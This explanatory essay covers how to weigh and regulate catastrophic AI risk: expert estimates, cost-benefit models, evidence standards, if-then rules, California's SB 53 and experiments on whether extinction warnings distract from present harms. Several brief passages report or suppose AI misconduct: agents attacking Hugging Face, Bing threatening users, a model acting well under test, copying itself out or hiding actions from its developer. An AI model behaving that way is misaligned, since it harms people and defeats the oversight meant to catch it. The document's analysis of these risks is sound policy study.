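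In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advise against combining the 24 figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is mainly a cause of other harms, and co-author Peter Slattery told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The combined probability depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every other catastrophe on the list were instead part of the one with the highest figure, the total would be 21.5%.

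MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is convincing for a million deaths but less so for a loss of $100 billion, since a single hurricane can cost more and governments do not treat every such loss as intolerable.

The study is most useful for comparing risks that could reach the top level in similar ways. It cannot show how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing mass unemployment, because its questions did not cover the difference between the two.

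### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the dollar value of removing existential risk from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next 10 to 20 years, Americans should be willing to give up roughly 5 to 10% of their income each year to remove it completely.

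Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if one gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

The pandemic comparison is imperfect because both the danger from AI and the effect of spending on it are much less certain. During the pandemic, people could watch the deaths mount each week, and they knew that staying at home would slow the virus. A 1% risk is also far larger than the risks from which economists estimate the value of a statistical life. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is a thousand times larger. Jones therefore also uses a model in which giving up income hurts more as people become poorer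 and spending removes only part of the risk.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones considered what people would lose by stopping AI. He supposed that using it raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. It makes sense to continue as long as the yearly gain exceeds the yearly expected loss:

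10% > 1% × *v*, or *v* < 10

Jones starts with *v* at about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less. If doubling anyone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, which is a common assumption, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years. Survivors would by then be about 55 times as rich, but there would have been a 33% chance of everyone dying. If extra income loses its value faster, so that each doubling adds half as much as the one before, *v* reaches 10 after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

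A seemingly technical assumption about the value of money therefore changes the acceptable risk of extinction from 4% to 33%. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI made them live longer, because both the gain and the possible loss would then be measured in years of life. Anyone who finds 33% absurd has good reason to doubt the assumption behind it, but the calculation at least makes that assumption explicit.

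### When the worst cases dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a cost-benefit calculation can break down when it includes catastrophes. He was writing about climate change, but the argument is general. It applies when the probability of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse, a pattern called a fat tail. Weitzman thought fat tails arise naturally when people have too little data to know how a system behaves in extreme conditions.

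Suppose that each time income halves, the harm to people doubles. There is a 1% chance that income falls to a half, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. If the harm counts as 2 when income halves, the expected harm is:

0.01 × 2 + 0.005 × 4 + 0.0025 × 8 + … = 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + …

The sum grows without limit, even though the chance that any of these disasters happens is only 2%. If each disaster were ten times less likely than the one before, the sum would approach 0.025. Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem because it seems to imply that, with a fat tail and this kind of harm, people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the danger.

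The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. Anyone who valued income that way would pay almost any price to avoid the tiniest chance of extinction from an asteroid, and people plainly do not. The theorem also gives no guidance on how to choose between several such dangers, since it would justify spending everything on each one. Nordhaus added that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens.

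Weitzman did not think anyone should spend an infinite amount, so he limited how bad the worst outcome could be, using something like the value of a statistical life. He pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit. Nordhaus's criticism does not refute this part of his argument. An analyst who estimates moderate losses carefully can still get the total badly wrong because of a guess about extreme ones.

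If only living people count, the loss from extinction is limited to the lives of everyone alive at the time. The expected loss is then finite, but it is proportional to the probability of extinction, and experts' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 100 or more. Nordhaus's point about changing course is reassuring for a slow process that people notice in time, but much less so for a loss of control, in which people may no longer be able to correct the mistake.

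### Counting people who do not exist yet

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent all the generations that could have followed. The Delphi scale gives both wars the same score.

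Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) how many people that might be. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives, even if nobody ever settles in space. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

10¹⁶ × 0.00000001 = 100,000,000

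Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs more than two million deaths in 500 years, and Bostrom's distant generations count for almost nothing. Discounting money is reasonable because people can invest it and their descendants will probably be richer. It is harder to justify giving suffering less weight because it happens later, a practice the economist Frank Ramsey called ethically indefensible in 1928. Some economists discount well-being only for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it. At 0.1% a year, a life in 500 years would count for about 60% as much as one today.

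A different objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is terrible only for those who die and for the plans and traditions they care about. But if possible people never count, there is nothing wrong with creating a child who is certain to have a life of pure misery. Many philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by saying that people have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones, though they disagree about how to justify the difference.

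This disagreement matters most for extinction. Under a permanent worldwide dictatorship, future people would exist and suffer, so someone who doesn't count it as a loss if future generations never exist could still think the total harm far greater than the harm to people alive today.

### Is it Pascal's wager?

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they might give up. Critics say that arguments about existential risk work the same way, by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom himself illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who promises his victim an enormous reward the next day in return for his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing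 over the wallet seem worthwhile. The same reasoning could justify almost any action if the numbers were big enough, which suggests that the method is flawed.

The comparison with Pascal's wager fits some arguments about AI better than others. The Dutch built dikes to withstand a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, or about 0.8% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. That is between the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the AI experts' 3%, and people don't usually call the dikes a Pascal's wager. A sceptic can reply that the Dutch figure has much better evidence, but that objection is about how well supported the AI estimates are, not how small they are.

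The objection is stronger against a project with a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Bostrom's figures make such a project worth 100 million lives, but nobody can estimate an effect that small, or even be sure that it is positive. A safety project might help a company release a dangerous model sooner, and even a tiny chance of that would count just as heavily against the project. The calculation cannot separate good projects from bad ones when the stakes are so large that almost any probability would justify a project.

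### Counting only people alive today

The case for preventing extinction does not need 10¹⁶ future lives. The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. American GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 1% of it for ten years, as Jones suggests, comes to about $3 trillion. The spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

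3 / 3,400 ≈ 0.09 percentage points

That works out at about $880 a year per American to avoid a risk of roughly 1 in 1,100. The calculation excludes people in other countries, future generations and any other benefits of the spending, such as fewer cyberattacks.

Whether a cut of 0.09 points is realistic depends on how large the risk is. The median AI expert in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1%, so the programme would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk. The median superforecaster put it at 0.03%, in which case removing all of the risk would be worth only about $1 trillion. Someone who accepts the superforecaster's estimate should reject Jones's 1% of GDP. They could still support spending $10 billion a year for a decade if it removed a tenth of the risk, since that would be worth about $100 billion.

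In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now undertake, even without counting distant generations. They note that it would not justify some measures that people who give those generations great weight might want, such as heavy sacrifices today for a very small reduction in risk. By the same arithmetic, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million to Americans now alive, which would pay for a small research team for a few years.

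## How much evidence should be needed before acting

Estimates such as Jones's show how much it would be worth paying to prevent extinction if the risk were as large as some experts believe. A government also has to decide whether the evidence for the risk is good enough to justify that spending or restricting AI companies. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about that decision.

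### Strength of evidence and standard of proof

The standard of proof in law depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a court is 80% sure that a man stole a car. In English and American law, that is enough for the owner to win a civil case, where the claim only has to be more likely true than false, but not enough to send the man to prison, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The police may have needed much less certainty to get a warrant to search his garage.

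In a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide the strength of evidence into how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information might change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about them differ widely. The third part matters most to a government that is considering waiting, because waiting is pointless if no useful information will arrive.

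The lack of past evidence that AI is dangerous is only weak evidence that it is safe, though some sceptics rely on it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that 60 years without AI that rapidly improves itself or works strategically against people should make everyone more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. For most of those years, however, no AI system could hold a sensible conversation, let alone threaten anyone. The record has also changed since then, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, seven months after the paper came out.

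### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess.

Evidence about AI risks is limited partly because researchers cannot reliably predict how a new model will behave. Developers also know things that outsiders do not, such as what data they used and which safety problems came up during development. Competition gives them a reason to release models before testing them thoroughly. Although a government cannot order a scientific breakthrough, it can require companies to share what they already know.

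The United Nations panel describes the dilemma similarly but puts more emphasis on the danger of delay. It warns that the evidence may come too late to use. When the panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to the UN press release. The panel also found little evidence about remedies. Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether they work. Officials who are convinced of a danger may therefore still not know how to reduce it.

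An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is, it will cause a catastrophe costing $1,000 billion unless the government restricts it, which costs $20 billion. A two-year study would settle whether the danger is real. If the government restricts the system at once, it pays $20 billion either way. If it waits, it pays for the restriction only if the study finds a danger, but the catastrophe may come first. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous system causes the catastrophe during those two years. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

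0.1 × (*q* × 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 20) = 2 + 98*q*

Waiting has a lower expected loss as long as *q* is below about 18%. People who agree on the 10% can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they differ on how soon the harm might come.

Suppose instead that the government can restrict the system for two years at a cost of $5 billion, and pay the other $15 billion only if the study confirms the danger. The expected cost of this plan is $6.5 billion, so waiting is cheaper only if *q* is below about 5%. A measure that is easy to undo therefore needs less evidence. Bengio and colleagues' warning about entrenchment matters here because a temporary rule that nobody repeals costs the full $20 billion.

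The example assumes that the study will give a clear answer. This is fairly realistic for fraud, since each year brings more cases. A government that waited too long to act on fraud can also still correct its mistake. For extinction, two years of research might settle very little, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

### The case for public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor want strong evidence before governments restrict AI, partly because they regard the published probabilities as guesses and partly because they are concerned about legitimacy. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they write that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials must be able to explain a restriction to the people it burdens, and a forecaster's unexplained number does not help them do so.

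Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. University laboratories and small companies that depend on these models would lose a great deal, while large companies that sell access to closed models might gain. The government would be asking the laboratories and small companies to accept this loss to guard against a danger they have some reason to doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask for different standards of evidence for different decisions. They do not object to companies using extinction forecasts in their own decisions, and they think forecasts can guide less burdensome policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, even if the forecasts do not convince every reasonable person. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from harm. Better computer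 security, for instance, is useful whether or not attackers have AI. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think a world that relies on a few companies or governments would be more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI would probably make a catastrophe more likely. If restrictions could have that effect, a government cannot decide whether to impose them on the basis of caution alone. But their claim also needs evidence.

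The legitimacy argument is persuasive for costly, permanent restrictions, but it goes too far if it means that governments may never act on disputed evidence. In early 2020 many governments closed schools before anyone knew how much children spread Covid-19. Some of those closures now look too long, but few people think the governments should have waited for proof before doing anything. Inaction also needs a justification. If companies build a technology that might kill everyone, they impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and those people can reasonably ask why their government allowed it.

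### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring very strong evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it. AI companies have much of the relevant information and little reason to publish anything embarrassing. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

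Evidence also tends to accumulate where research is easy. A harm that appears in a laboratory test gets more attention than one that spreads slowly through society, and a harm with precedents gets more than one without. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, so anyone who had judged its safety only by the outcomes of its earlier flights would have found no evidence of danger.

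Companies can exploit a demand for proof. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take "no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill because of its emphasis on hypothetical risks. They also point out that an essay in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. The essay later acknowledged that some affiliations were unlisted but did not say what they were.

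Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the essay's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was asking for more proof when good evidence existed. No comparable evidence exists for extinction from AI. Looking only at famous cases of delay also leaves out false alarms. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists found that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people.

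Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. It can also be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should ban whatever might be dangerous.

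They list 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outside experts, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part, while the United States had only one, a government AI institute. They expect the main burden to be paperwork, some of it for companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Many of the larger developers had already promised to take some of these measures voluntarily.

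Critics worry that process rules will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information these rules produce convinced policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good answer if officials judge the information fairly, but a company might still fear that they will react to one alarming incident report and ignore a thousand reassuring ones.

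The two sides are closer on process rules than their rhetoric suggests, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. The harder disagreement is about substantive rules for a danger that might arrive before the reports are useful. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within five years will not be satisfied with a register of models. But Casper and colleagues' argument for acting without much evidence does not extend to a ban, so that person must argue separately that the danger is likely enough and close enough to justify one.

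### Rules that respond to evidence

In the essay with the unlisted company ties, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also want researchers to measure how much risk AI adds to existing dangers and to plan in advance how policy should respond to different conditions.

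If-then commitments set out in advance what evidence would trigger action. A government could decide today that if a model copies itself to outside computers during a test, its developer may not release it until independent experts confirm that it can be contained. People can support this rule without agreeing on how likely such copying is, because a sceptic who expects no model to do this loses little by accepting the rule, and a worried person gets a restriction in the case they fear.

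Such a rule can fail if a model recognises the test and behaves well until its release, or if a company under competitive pressure reinterprets the condition once its model meets it. The warning sign must also appear long enough before the catastrophe for people to act. If a model became able to escape and to do enormous damage at about the same time, the restriction would come too late.

Casper and colleagues complain that the essay's milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. One milestone is a taxonomy of risks, which the AI Risk Repository had arguably already provided when the essay appeared. A government could therefore keep calling for more research indefinitely. Supporters of if-then rules can make a similar complaint about process rules, because risk assessments achieve little if nobody has said which findings would lead to action.

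In **robust decision-making**, a method that researchers at RAND helped to develop, analysts test each policy against a wide range of possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They do this without first agreeing on a single best estimate. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done.

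In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion. Testing and reporting rules cost $1 billion and remove 30% of the risk, while a ban costs $100 billion and removes 90% of it. The table gives the expected total cost of each policy, in billions of dollars, for three estimates of the risk.

| Policy | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 30 | 300 | 170 |
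| Testing and reporting | 1.7 | 22 | 211 | 81 |
| Ban | 100.1 | 103 | 130 | 99.1 |

Testing and reporting is the best policy only if the risk is 3%, but it has the smallest maximum regret, meaning that at worst it falls short of the best policy by less than the other policies do at their worst.

This result depends on the range of estimates. If analysts add a future with a 50% risk, testing and reporting costs $351 billion in that future and a ban costs $150 billion. The maximum regret for testing and reporting rises to $201 billion, and the ban now has the smallest maximum regret. Robust decision-making doesn't require analysts to choose one estimate, but they still have to decide which estimates are too extreme to include. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep a negligible risk in the range and might leave out 50%, while Yudkowsky would think 50% far too low.

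### Who decides what counts

The estimates and the list of outcomes worth preventing come largely from a small field of researchers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised that field from within in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has shaped the field from the start. It combines transhumanism (the view that it is valuable for humans to develop into more advanced beings), total utilitarianism (the view that people should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy lives) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on people alive now). Few people hold all of these views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism,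 the much broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

These values affect the definition of the risk. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's account of existential risk would count a billion years of sustainable and fair living without much new technology as an existential catastrophe. Most people would not put that future in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone understands society well enough to tell in advance which global catastrophes would be existential.

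Another concern is the influence of wealthy donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, which two billionaires founded, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it was for existential risk. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous for a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group to have so much influence over decisions that affect everyone.

In the book-chapter version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from destroying civilisation with a new technology. An authoritarian government could take over such a system and use it to stay in power permanently. If emergency measures require little evidence, an attempt to reduce one existential risk could therefore increase another.

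*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy groups in the global North describe AI risk in ways that overlook people in poorer countries. It makes the same criticism of many discussions of immediate harms, so shifting attention to those harms would not solve the problem.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct. Their criticism is strongest for outcomes that people would survive, because whether those outcomes are catastrophes depends on what sort of future people want. It is weaker for extinction, because people don't need to be transhumanists to object to it, and Jones's calculations include only people alive today. The public should have a large say in how much risk is tolerable, as Dutch voters do through their parliament, but a vote cannot settle whether a virus could reach every person on Earth.

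### What the law already requires

Lawmakers can act without settling the argument about extinction, as they did in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, and said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then sought advice from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three.

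SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
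- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

Both extinction and an accident that injured 51 people would pass this threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for a global catastrophe, ten million deaths, is 200,000 times higher. The definition leaves out mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment, because neither is a single incident of the kinds on the list.

The low evidence threshold makes sense because SB 53 mainly imposes process rules. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, including publishing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers cannot avoid these duties by arguing that extinction is improbable. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds on similar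 grounds. The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, but a company covered by mistake has to do some extra paperwork, and governments do not yet have a better measure.

Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to study four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must model each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art".

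The code therefore applies the same procedure to loss of control as to risks with far better evidence. But it does not specify which modelling methods count as state of the art. For cyberattacks, a company could use the six-step method that Murray and colleagues tested. Loss of control has no method with a comparable record, so two companies could submit very different models and both claim to have complied.

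The code also leaves signatories to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. An AI company therefore both estimates the risk and proposes the limit, although regulators can challenge its reasoning. In the Netherlands, by contrast, water authorities calculate the risk of flooding, but the government sets the limit of 1 in 100,000. The code partly meets the demand for public justification, because companies have to explain their criteria, but it gives the public much less say than Cremer and Kemp want.

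### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Even an inexpensive policy has a drawback if it takes attention away from a more urgent problem. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replied by asking why people should not care about both. Whether people can care about both is partly an empirical question.

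Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms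 were and how serious they would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. The 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because, even if all 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

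In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating instead rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

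*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim that extinction risks distract people from immediate harms "simply is not true". The experiments support only the narrower claim that reading a few headlines about extinction does not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. Participants gave their ratings after a single exposure, so the results do not show what years of such headlines would do. The participants also came from an online panel that was balanced for gender and political views but may not represent the public in other ways.

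People can worry about several risks at once more easily than a parliament can debate several bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. Researchers could compare how much time and money governments spent on bias, fraud and extinction risk before and after warnings of extinction became prominent. They would have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of improvements in AI, which might increase attention to all three.

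Campaigners also have to consider which messages move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their finding is about persuasion, so it does not show which risk is larger.

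Whether the two concerns compete also depends on the policy. A laboratory that spends its whole budget on preventing an AI takeover has nothing left to study biased hiring software. But a law that protects whistleblowers could help both an employee who discovers that a model discriminates against job applicants and one who discovers that a model has been hiding its actions from its developer.
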